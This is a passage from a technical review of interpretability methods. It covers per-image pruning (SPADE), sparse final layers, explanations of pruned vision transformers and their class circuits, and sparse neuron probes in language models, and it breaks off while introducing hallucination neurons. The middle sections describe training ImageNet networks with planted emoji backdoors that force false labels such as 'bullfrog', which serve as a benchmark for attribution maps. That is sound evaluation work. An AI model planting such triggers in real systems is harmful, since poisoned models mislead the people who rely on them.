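The layer-wise objective gives no special weight to the units that the decision depends on, and it doesn't take into account which class the user wants explained. Refitting can also shift credit between inputs. If $z = u + v$ and the two inputs are equal on every altered copy of the image, then $2u$ fits $z$ exactly and $v$ can be pruned. Ablating $v$ halves $z$ in the full network but has no effect in the pruned network, so the pruned network gets the mechanism wrong even though its fit is exact.

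Small errors can also accumulate, because SPADE fits each layer to inputs from the full network, but in the pruned copy each layer receives inputs from other sparse layers. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues evaluate the maps but don't report the copy's output fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same answer as the full network.

### Emoji patches with a known answer

Judging a map is difficult because nobody knows which pixels the network used. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) got around this by training a network to respond to patches they had chosen. They trained an ImageNet network further on data in which a few images had a patch, such as a smiley, and a false label. The network then classified 95.8% of test images with the smiley as "bullfrog".

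Soltani Moakhar and colleagues planted four emoji in a ResNet-50 in the same way, using 400 training images for each. The first two made the network label images of any class "bullfrog" and "albatross", respectively. The third made it label red wolves "goose", and the fourth made it label wallets "orangutan". They tested only on images that the network classified correctly without the emoji and as the planted class with it. A good map of such an image should mark the emoji.

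Their score is the chance that a random pixel inside the patch ranks above a random pixel outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 100% and random guessing scores about 50%. Like the deletion score, it depends only on the ranking.

### A sparse final layer for comparison

The main rival in their tests was a method from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. Wong and colleagues leave most of the network alone and retrain only its last layer, which adds up a few thousand features to score each class. For a linear regression with features $X$, targets $y$ and weights $\beta$, their objective is

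$$\min_{\beta,\beta_0}\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right).$$

The last term pushes many weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet, each class needed only 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%.

A short list of features describes the sparse layer much better than it describes the original. With only the ten highest-weighted features per class, the sparse layer reached 69.78% accuracy and the original 58.46%. Without those ten, the sparse layer fell to 10.84%, and the original only to 55.22%. People could also predict the sparse layer more easily. After seeing pictures of five features, they correctly picked which of three images had the highest class score 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the original (guessing would give 33%).

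The short list describes a different network from the original, so what it shows may not carry over. Wong and colleagues checked this in one case, where the sparse layer of a toxicity classifier seemed to treat words about identity as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% of the time with the original. So the sparse version revealed a real fault in the original, though it somewhat exaggerated the fault.

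### Results on the patches

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on 111 patched images. The table gives six of them and the average over all ten.

| Explanation method | Full network | SPADE | FastSPADE | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 87.87 | 96.21 | 93.91 | 88.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 89.61 | 96.10 | 93.55 | 89.89 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 90.81 | 99.21 | 98.03 | 93.99 |
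| Occlusion | 88.29 | 95.40 | 90.90 | 87.84 |
| LIME | 90.69 | 95.47 | 93.94 | 91.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 95.73 | 97.08 | 95.81 | 95.82 |
| Average of ten | 91.01 | 96.55 | 94.34 | 91.50 |

SPADE improved all ten methods and more than halved the average gap to a perfect score, while the sparse final layer hardly helped. The difference is probably due to where the pruning happens. When Soltani Moakhar and colleagues pruned only the final layer for each image, the average score stayed at about 90. When they pruned only the last of ResNet-50's four blocks, to 99% sparsity, it rose to 95.6. Pruning any one of the three earlier blocks that heavily lowered it to between 57 and 68.

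Sparsity alone was clearly not enough. The unpruned network scored 90.1. On the same test, a copy pruned for the image itself scored 95.6, but a copy pruned for a different image with the same emoji scored 69.7, and one pruned for 10,240 random images scored 56.0. The pruning therefore has to fit the image. The scores are weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a copy pruned for other images may no longer recognise the emoji at all.

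### Tuning, and an easy target

SPADE needs a sparsity level for every layer, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose these levels separately for each explanation method to maximise the patch score on about 100 images. The full network has nothing to tune, so part of SPADE's improvement over it could come from fitting these levels to the test.

Overfitting to four particular emoji can't explain most of the improvement. A simple schedule with no search, in which sparsity rises steadily from zero in the first layer to 99% in the last, raised the average from 90.09 to 93.51. That is about 60% of the gain from tuned levels, which reached 95.78, though the schedule didn't work well with FastSPADE. The levels tuned on ImageNet also helped when applied to networks for recognising faces and food, with other patches. The average rose from 80.71 to 88.80 on faces and from 83.54 to 95.33 on food. Not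 every method improved, and LIME fell from 75.58 to 62.42 on faces.

The harder objection is that the patch test may reward methods for redrawing edges. Guided backpropagation tends to do this, and an emoji has plenty of edges. It scores 95.73 on the full network, although it fails the randomisation test. Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with a plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network. They used a different score, the correlation between the map and the patch. Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues didn't include an edge detector, so it is hard to say how much better a score of 96 is than what an edge detector would get.

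The test also suits sparse explanations unusually well because all the evidence is supposed to lie in one compact patch, so a method that suppresses everything else will tend to do well. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to images whose evidence is more spread out. Casper and colleagues note that planted associations tend to be strong, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

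Even the planted answer may be incomplete. Casper and colleagues trained some patches to work on only one class by also showing them on other classes with the correct label. The network then has to recognise both the patch and the object beneath it, so a map that marks the object is partly right. A larger run with FastSPADE and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 21,121 images, is consistent with this. On the full network, the class-specific patches for red wolf and wallet scored about 87, while the patches that work on any class scored 91 and 96. Pruning raised the red-wolf and wallet scores to 96.6 and 93.0, but if the wolf or the wallet was part of the cause, some of that rise came from leaving it out of the map.

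*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test using planted patches. The test replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the unpatched image, then runs the network again. If the map is good, the network should stop predicting the planted class and predict the original one again. Replacing only the emoji's outline would not be enough if most of the emoji remained. Nobody appears to have tried this test on SPADE.

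### Ordinary images

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested FastSPADE without patches. They made maps from the pruned copy and used insertion and deletion to measure how well those maps ranked pixels by their importance to the full network. This is the most direct check of whether an explanation of the copy applies to the full network.

| Explanation method | Insertion, full → pruned (higher is better) | Deletion, full → pruned (lower is better) |
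|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 29.90 → 34.26 | 14.95 → 12.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 46.34 → 52.92 | 9.71 → 10.35 |
| Occlusion | 32.76 → 48.95 | 11.58 → 9.62 |
| LIME | 73.19 → 65.42 | 14.69 → 16.31 |
| Average of ten | 44.18 → 47.20 | 10.62 → 9.82 |

Insertion improved for eight methods and deletion for seven. The average gain was modest, and more than half of the insertion gain came from occlusion alone. The other nine methods gained about 1.6 points on average.

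LIME had by far the best insertion score on the full network, and pruning made it worse on both tests. LIME masks many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Some of these masked images look very little like the original, and the pruned copy only has to behave like the full network near the original. That may be why pruning hurts LIME but helps occlusion, which hides one small square at a time. When Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose the sparsity levels by insertion score instead of by patches, LIME recovered only to 68.76. LIME on the full network still had a better insertion score than any method did with pruning.

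### Asking people which region matters

SPADE can also change a neuron's feature visualisation, a synthetic image that makes the neuron respond as strongly as possible. The ordinary visualisation for the class "lighter" did little to explain why ResNet-50 had put pictures of a matchstick and a spotlight in that class. After SPADE pruned the network for each picture, the visualisation showed match heads for the matchstick and flames for the spotlight.

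To test whether such images help people, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues took 100 pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. In each picture they marked one region for the correct class and a separate one for the predicted class. For each rating, one of 24 volunteers saw a visualisation of one class, without its name, and chose the region that matched it or declined to choose. The study collected 746 ratings.

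| Response | Full network | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the reference region | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Chose the other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Declined to choose | 22.9% | 12.6% |

Over half of the 13-point gain came from people declining less often. Among those who chose, agreement rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. Pruning thus made the visualisations easier to use and the choices somewhat more accurate. The study pruned the last block to 99%, so tuning isn't a concern.

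The reference regions came from another explanation method, Score-CAM, so the volunteers were agreeing with a map rather than a known cause. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Score-CAM*. It adds up a network's activation maps, weighting each one by its effect on the class score. They report that it passes the randomisation test, but it can still mark the wrong place. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that can't use the bottom 24% of its input. Score-CAM still gave that strip 18.5% to 19.9% of the map's total strength, measured by its norm.

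Soltani Moakhar and colleagues reasonably reply that they ran Score-CAM on the full network, so the agreement can't come from pruning both sides. Random errors in the reference would also affect both conditions and tend to shrink the difference between them. But a bias that Score-CAM shares with pruned visualisations could still inflate that difference. Repeating the study with planted patches as the reference would rule this out.

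### Why pruning might help

The proposed explanation is that pruning for one image separates concepts that share a neuron by removing the connections that serve the irrelevant concepts. In a toy example, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a small network to recognise points inside either of two circles. The ordinary visualisation of its output neuron always landed in the larger circle. After they pruned the network for a point in the smaller circle, the visualisation landed in the smaller circle instead.

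In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues present this mechanism as demonstrated, but in the paper itself they call it a conjecture that needs more evidence. The caution is right, because pruning also made gradients steadier, which could improve a map without separating any concepts. When they added random noise to an image, pruning raised the average similarity between the resulting gradients from 0.736 to 0.772. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the removed weights carried the unrelated concepts.

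Soltani Moakhar and colleagues have released their code and a network with the planted emoji, but nobody seems to have independently replicated their work or directly extended their method of pruning for each image. The closest recent studies, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) and *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), examine networks with permanently removed weights.

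## Explanations of permanently pruned networks

SPADE discards its pruned copy after explaining one image. Engineers more often prune a network permanently, to save memory and time, and then finetune it, which means training it a little further to recover lost accuracy. The resulting network has different weights, so an explanation that is true of it can be false of the original. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang removed 70% of an image transformer's weights and finetuned the rest. The pruned network gave the same top answer as the original on 87.8% of 5,000 test images. Finetuning without pruning already lowered agreement to 90.0%. With 90% of the weights removed, agreement was 65.1%.

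Someone who will deploy the pruned network doesn't need its explanation to hold for the original network. It is then more useful to ask whether pruning makes the network easier to explain accurately. Testing this requires comparing maps of two different networks, but most scores for maps also depend on the network.

### Favourable results for attribution maps

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* reports some of the clearest gains. Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained, up to 70% sparsity. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the unpruned network. The Gini index of the maps rose until about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, then levelled off.

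Under the ROAD removal test, plain gradients scored best at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients gained nothing up to 20% and scored best between 50% and 70%. But the maps looked noisier again from 50% onwards, so the best scores and the cleanest maps for integrated gradients came from different networks. Heavy pruning also made the image patterns that the network seemed to group together less distinct. For the class "parachute", these patterns began to mix with unrelated textures at 30% pruning, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant.

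Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, pruned traffic-sign classifiers by only 10% to 20%. They describe the resulting maps as clearer, with sharper outlines of pedestrians, but for VGG-16 networks pruned after training, the Gini index stayed within 0.01 of the unpruned value. Pruning before training made some maps less sparse, lowering the index by as much as 0.25. The claim of greater clarity therefore rests on example pictures.

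On American signs, accuracy under ROAD fell faster for most of the pruned VGG-16 networks than for the unpruned one. On German signs, the curves overlapped. The unpruned ResNet-18 had an almost flat curve on the American signs, and Suwal and colleagues conclude from this that its maps were unfaithful. But the curve would also be flat if the network could still classify signs with many pixels replaced, however good the maps were. A comparison with a random ranking of pixels would help to tell these cases apart, but they don't report one.

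Other studies found only that pruning did little harm, a weaker result. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, pruned networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. They scored Grad-CAM's explanations by removing image regions in the order it ranked them and measuring the change in the output. When they pruned individual weights, the scores did not drop much until about 90% sparsity, but when they removed whole channels or filters, the scores tended to fall sooner. Each pruning method came with its own network design or training setup, so the difference may not be due to the pruning. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, likewise found that pruning ResNet-50 did not increase the number of units matching human-recognisable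 concepts, and that this number stayed the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, scored attribution maps by how much of the attribution fell inside the object's outline. They found "sweet spots" where this score and accuracy both improved, at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50, but none for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. On the two ResNets, the score stayed level or rose as heavier pruning lowered accuracy. The score doesn't test faithfulness, since a failing network may be relying on pixels outside the object.

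The method of pruning also matters at high sparsity. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps of medical images from networks pruned to 95% sparsity. Networks pruned with SNIP kept maps centred on the lesion, much like those of the unpruned network, while networks pruned with GraSP gave broader maps. Preserving the activations was not enough to keep the maps reliable, because Grad-CAM also uses gradients.

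### Which maps people preferred

Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, collected 37,500 answers from crowd workers judging Grad-CAM maps of a VGG-16 network. In the first study, workers saw maps from the full network and from one with half its weights, and chose which network seemed more reasonable. Of those who had a preference, 53.4% chose the pruned network, but workers rated the two as equal in 38.7% of all answers. When the pruned network kept one weight in 32, the preference reversed, and 52.9% chose the full network.

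A larger experiment used a scale from −2 to 2 and compared every pair of four networks. In a final experiment, workers saw only the 10% of each image that Grad-CAM ranked highest and had to name the object.

| Share of weights left | Average rating against the other networks | Workers who named the object |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.017 | 85.8% |
| 1/2 | 0.007 | 86.4% |
| 1/4 | −0.006 | 82.1% |
| 1/8 | 0.015 | 81.2% |
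| 1/32 | not rated | 81.3% |

The ratings are too close to zero to show a preference. Workers who rated the same pair of maps typically differed by about one point, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect). With 2,500 answers for each pair of networks, averages this small can easily arise by luck. The half-pruned network's advantage in the naming task is 14 answers out of 2,500. The drop of about four points in that task at heavier pruning is better supported, and it contradicts the ratings, in which the network with an eighth of its weights scored highest.

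Both experiments measure how legible the explanations are. For one picture of a chainsaw, Weber and colleagues noticed that three of the five networks seemed to rely on the person's pose and a tree. Hardly any workers could name the object from those networks' maps, although the maps may have correctly shown what the networks relied on.

### A dense network with the same finetuning

*Sparse but Not Simpler* controls for the extra training that pruned networks usually get in these comparisons. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, mainly with Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of magnitude and typical input size. Zhang then finetuned the pruned networks for two more passes through the training data. As a control, the original dense network, which keeps all its weights, got the same finetuning.

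Finetuning the dense network raised its maps' insertion score from 0.599 to 0.708, partly by raising the network's confidence from 0.78 to 0.89. The maps of the network pruned to 70% scored 0.662, so pruning removed some of that gain. Without the finetuned dense network as a control, the pruned network's improvement over the original would look like a benefit of pruning.

For single units, the control changes the conclusion in the opposite direction. Zhang measured how well a unit's activation separates one class from the others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The average for the units most important to each class fell from 0.853 to 0.791 with pruning and finetuning, but finetuning alone had lowered it to 0.773. Compared with finetuning alone, pruning helped slightly in this network and hurt slightly in a second one, DeiT-B. Across the measures of units, sparse autoencoder features and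 maps, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons.

### Modular weights, larger circuits

Pruning did make the weights more modular, meaning that they divide more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. For each of the transformer's feed-forward blocks, Zhang divided the units into 12 groups $V_1, \dots, V_{12}$ and computed

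$$\text{cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(V_i, \bar V_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(V_i)}, \qquad \text{modularity gap} = \text{cut}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{cut}_{\text{real}} .$$

Here $W(V_i,\bar V_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(V_i)$ is the total strength of all its connections. Any sparse network is easier to divide, and subtracting the network's cut from the average cut after shuffling its weights corrects for this. The gap was 0.27 in the dense network, with or without finetuning, and rose to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. When the shuffles kept the removed weights in place and moved only the surviving ones, the gap at 70% was 0.33. Most of the added modularity therefore comes from which weights the pruning removed.

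More modular weights might be expected to give simpler decisions. To test this, Zhang looked for class circuits, sets of nodes that reproduce the network's yes-or-no decision about one class when every other node takes its average value. A node here is one activation, or one attention head's query, key or value, and the network has 74,160 of them. The search learns a number $m_i$ for each node, keeps the node if $m_i > 0$, and minimises

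$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z^m(x),\, y(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(m_i) .$$

The cross-entropy term CE penalises disagreement between the circuit's scores $z^m$ and the full network's own decision $y$. The sum is a smooth count of the nodes kept.

Using the network's own decisions instead of the correct labels was important. Zhang trained circuits on swapped labels, so that images of an unrelated class counted as the target class. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19.0% of the dense network's nodes. The intact network doesn't classify images this way, so a search that rewards correct labels can find a small subnetwork that does something the network doesn't do.

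A second precaution concerns LayerNorm, an operation throughout the transformer that divides activations by their standard deviation. Ablating nodes shrinks that deviation, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left, an effect first noticed in work on language models. If the deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, an activation of 1 comes out as 2 instead of 0.5, and a few nodes can stand in for many. Zhang's LayerNorm clamp divides by

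$$\max(s_{\text{clean}}, s),$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the deviation in the full network on the same input and $s$ is the current one. In the example it divides by 2, so the output stays at 0.5.

The circuits also have to match their networks equally well, because a circuit can always be smaller if it may be less accurate. Zhang measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance:

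$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} .$$

If a heavily pruned network predicts a class on only 10 of 100 images, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest kappa among the networks' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until their kappa fell to that level. The table gives averages over 100 classes, with finetuning on labels.

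| Network | Modularity gap | Circuit size (% of nodes) | Circuit's share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 0.54 | 15.8 | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned | 1.03 | 15.8 | 24.9% |

Pruning enlarged the circuits by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, counting two further networks that learned from the dense network's outputs instead of labels. In a separate comparison, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights at the two levels of sparsity, but only because the whole network had fewer. The circuits for different classes did not become more separate.

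The evidence that circuits don't shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grow. Without the clamp, the pruned circuits were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller than the dense ones, though chance could explain both differences. The search also misses smaller circuits. With a stronger penalty on size, it found dense circuits that reached the same kappa with 7.3 points fewer nodes. Zhang found growth at three penalty strengths, but growth of less than one point is small compared with the 7.3 points the search missed.

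Across the 100 classes, the change in a class's circuit also had no clear correlation with the change in its units, sparse autoencoder features or attribution maps (absolute correlations were at most 0.15). If pruning had simplified how the network decides about certain classes, those classes should have improved on several measures together.

### Fragile networks get good deletion scores

Pruning lowered the deletion area of the attribution maps, which normally counts as an improvement. Zhang checked this against random pixel rankings on the same 2,000 images.

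| Network | Deletion area, map | Deletion area, random ranking | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Dense, finetuned | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

Random rankings improved even more than the maps did. The heavily pruned network loses confidence whichever pixels are removed first, so its low deletion area is almost no evidence that the map is faithful. The pruned networks were more fragile to internal changes too. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned network kept 50%, and the 90%-pruned network kept 2%. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that pruning also makes ordinary image classifiers more sensitive to corrupted images.

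The shrinking gain slightly overstates how much the maps worsened, because a map's gain over a random ranking can't exceed the random ranking's own area. As a share of that area, the gain is 45% for the dense network, 43% at 70% sparsity and 10% at 90%. By this measure, moderate pruning left the maps about as good as before, and heavy pruning made them much worse.

The insertion results are more favourable. The map's score minus the random score is 0.20 for the dense network, 0.32 after finetuning, 0.35 at 70% sparsity and 0.26 at 90%. A fragile network recovers its confidence only after most of an image has been inserted, so a random order scores very badly and almost any sensible order beats it. When Zhang instead divided the insertion score by the network's confidence on the whole image, the finetuned dense network scored 0.790 and the pruned ones 0.766 and 0.577. A random baseline is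 necessary, but it doesn't make scores from different networks fully comparable.

### Restoring the weights of one circuit

The study's best evidence that a sparse set can identify causes comes from the dense network's circuits. Zhang pruned the dense network to 70% in one step, without finetuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then put back some of the weights removed from that class's dense circuit and measured how much of the lost log-probability returned.

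Restoring the pruned weights in a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning, summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Restoring weights from outside the circuit, matched to the circuit's weights by layer and pruning score, also undid less than 42%. When the circuit and outside weights were matched exactly in number in every layer and score range, restoring the circuit weights undid 94% of the damage and restoring the outside weights undid 8%. For the class "American alligator", pruning lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92%.

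Zhang also tried choosing which weights to restore by their estimated importance to the class, without using a circuit. Restoring the weights chosen with the best of these scores undid 65% of the damage, compared with 95% for the circuit in the same test. With some scores based on gradients in the pruned network, restoring the chosen weights made the network predict the class for nearly every image, which Zhang didn't count as a repair. Restoring the circuit hardly changed how often the network wrongly predicted the class.

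This result shows much more than output fidelity. The search found each circuit in the intact network, using only that network's decisions, and the circuit then predicted which missing weights mattered in a damaged network that the search had not used. The result doesn't establish what each node does. Two searches that differed only in their random details agreed on the circuits' sizes, but only 65% of the nodes chosen by either search were chosen by both. The circuits are sparse, and there is strong evidence that they are causally relevant, but 15% of 74,160 nodes is about 11,000, which is far too many for a person to read.

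### Which favourable results survive the controls

No favourable study of attribution maps reports both a dense network with matched extra training and a random ranking for each network. Suwal and colleagues come closest to separating pruning from finetuning by also testing traffic-sign networks that weren't finetuned after pruning. Most of these had steeper ROAD curves too, so extra training can't fully explain the result, but fragility could. In the ImageNette study, every pruned network restarted from the initial weights of the unpruned one, which makes extra training less of a concern. The study would still need several unpruned networks to show how much the scores vary between training runs.

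Fragility is a weaker objection to the gains at light pruning. In Zhang's transformer, the deletion area for random rankings was almost the same at 10%, 30% and 50% sparsity as in the finetuned dense network, and fell only at 70%. But the maps' deletion area hardly changed at those lighter levels either. The gains for integrated gradients at 50% to 70% are more doubtful, since fragility may appear in that range. The human study by Weber and colleagues did not require a random ranking of pixels, but it compared finetuned pruned networks with an unpruned one that had no matching extra training.

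Zhang's results don't directly refute findings on convolutional networks, because Zhang pruned individual weights in two transformers already trained with labels on ImageNet. The deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, which may disrupt a fragile network more than ROAD's milder filler does. The error ranges reflect variation between classes, but not between repeated finetuning runs or circuit searches. The restoration test used only dense circuits and one-step pruning to 70%. Zhang suggests that pruning doesn't make circuits smaller because it removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, whereas language models trained with sparse weights from the start do have smaller circuits. Zhang has not yet tested this idea by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights.

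## Sparse probes that read a concept from a few neurons

The class circuits that Zhang found in a vision transformer had about 11,000 nodes each. Researchers who study language models often hope to find just a handful of neurons, or even a single one, that registers a concept such as "this text is in French". They look for such neurons with probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations.

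To train a probe, the experimenter runs labelled texts through the network, records the activations $a^{(i)}$ of one layer on each text $i$, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that predict the label $z_i$. An ordinary linear probe can give weight to every neuron in the layer. A $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ of them:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \ell\big(z_i,\; w\cdot a^{(i)} + b\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w\rVert_0 \le k .$$

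The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions. The size limit is the same as in the pruning objective for critical pathways, but a probe is trained to match a label that a person supplied rather than the network's own output. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't establish even output fidelity.

### Choosing the neurons

A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 170 billion different sets of three, so trying them all is impractical. The simplest shortcut scores each neuron by how much its average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, then keeps the top $k$. Another trains an ordinary probe with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights) and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. Adaptive thresholding alternates between dropping the weakest neurons and retraining the probe. Optimal sparse probing searches for a provably best set, which is feasible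 only for small $k$.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) established the method for modern language models. They probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts in ten collections, including human and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. The table gives average F1 scores on new data, using the best layer for each concept. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect probe scores 1.

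| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search (one-minute limit) | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The choice of method makes little difference, and the crudest one does almost as well as the one that takes the most compute. Eight random neurons score 0.755, so a decent score from several neurons means little unless it is compared with the score from a random set.

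### Concepts with their own neuron, and concepts without one

The concepts that single neurons represent most clearly are properties of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only on French text, on Go code, or on US patent documents. They don't claim to have proven that these neurons respond to only one concept, because a neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in the test data.

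Compound words, by contrast, can take several neurons to identify. Many early neurons distinguish "social security" from other phrases containing "social" or "security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of these neurons separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases tested. For example, if each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and on a different set of unrelated phrases, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase.

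For a few concepts, no small set of neurons was enough. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

Larger models represented concepts more sparsely on average, most visibly for programming languages and facts about people. Sparsity hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. Some simple concepts became less sparse, perhaps because a large model can represent "all capitals" with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

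The label can also mislead. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to affect the score.

### Two neurons with the same information

Probe accuracy is evidence that a neuron carries information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information. Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 on French text and 0 on other text, with occasional errors, so a probe can reach 99% accuracy using either one. Later layers read only A, and the output is $y = 3a$, where $a$ is A's activation. A one-neuron probe may select either neuron, and its training data can't show which one affects the output.

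The same happens with an L1 penalty. When two neurons are identical, the probe's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_A + w_B = c$. For positive weights, the penalty is $|w_A| + |w_B| = c$ however the probe divides the total, so the division depends on small accidents in the sample. An L2 penalty, $w_A^2 + w_B^2$, is lowest when the two weights are equal, so a probe trained with it would include both neurons.

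Ablation distinguishes A from B, but one ablation may not be enough. The table shows the output on a French text for the network above and for another that uses whichever neuron has the larger activation.

| Neurons set to zero | $y = 3a$ | $y = 3\max(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the second network, removing A has no effect because B takes over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2. A null result can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the neuron or that another neuron can take over. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the result, which takes little effort. If the new probe still reads the concept, the ablation didn't remove the information. The same study found that, in every pretrained model it tested, the layer where a probe reads best differed from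 the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

### Zeroing neurons and shifting them

Gurnee and colleagues ran the ablation test on some of the neurons their probes had found. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, the rise was 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed, so the effect was at least specific to French. Ablating single neurons that encoded a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The model may have computed the fact earlier, or other neurons may have encoded it too.

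Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already found ablation uninformative in multilingual BERT, an older model that represents each word with 768 units per layer. They could usually zero 200 to 400 of these without changing the output. So they shifted the selected units towards another value of the attribute instead, for example from masculine to feminine:

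$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big),$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the average of unit $j$ over words with value $z$, and $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. In one layer, shifting 50 units produced the right Spanish word with the wrong gender 37% of the time. Zeroing the same 50 never did.

They also compared three rankings of the units, two from probes and one from the difference in averages. The difference ranking was usually the weakest for probing but often the best for changing the output. For Spanish grammatical number in the last layer, shifting 80 units chosen by the difference ranking switched 40% of words between singular and plural, while shifting 150 chosen by a linear probe switched 23%. For English tense in that layer, the linear probe's ranking did slightly better, 51% to 46%, but needed twice as many units.

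This shows that a ranking that works well for probing can work poorly for intervention. However, the comparison favours the difference ranking, which selects the units that the intervention moves furthest, because the size of each shift depends on the difference in averages. Moving a unit by eight times the normal difference may also change the output through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

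### Hallucination neurons

The most prominent recent claim for sparse probes concerns hallucinations, false answers that a model gives as if they were true. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron $j$ they computed

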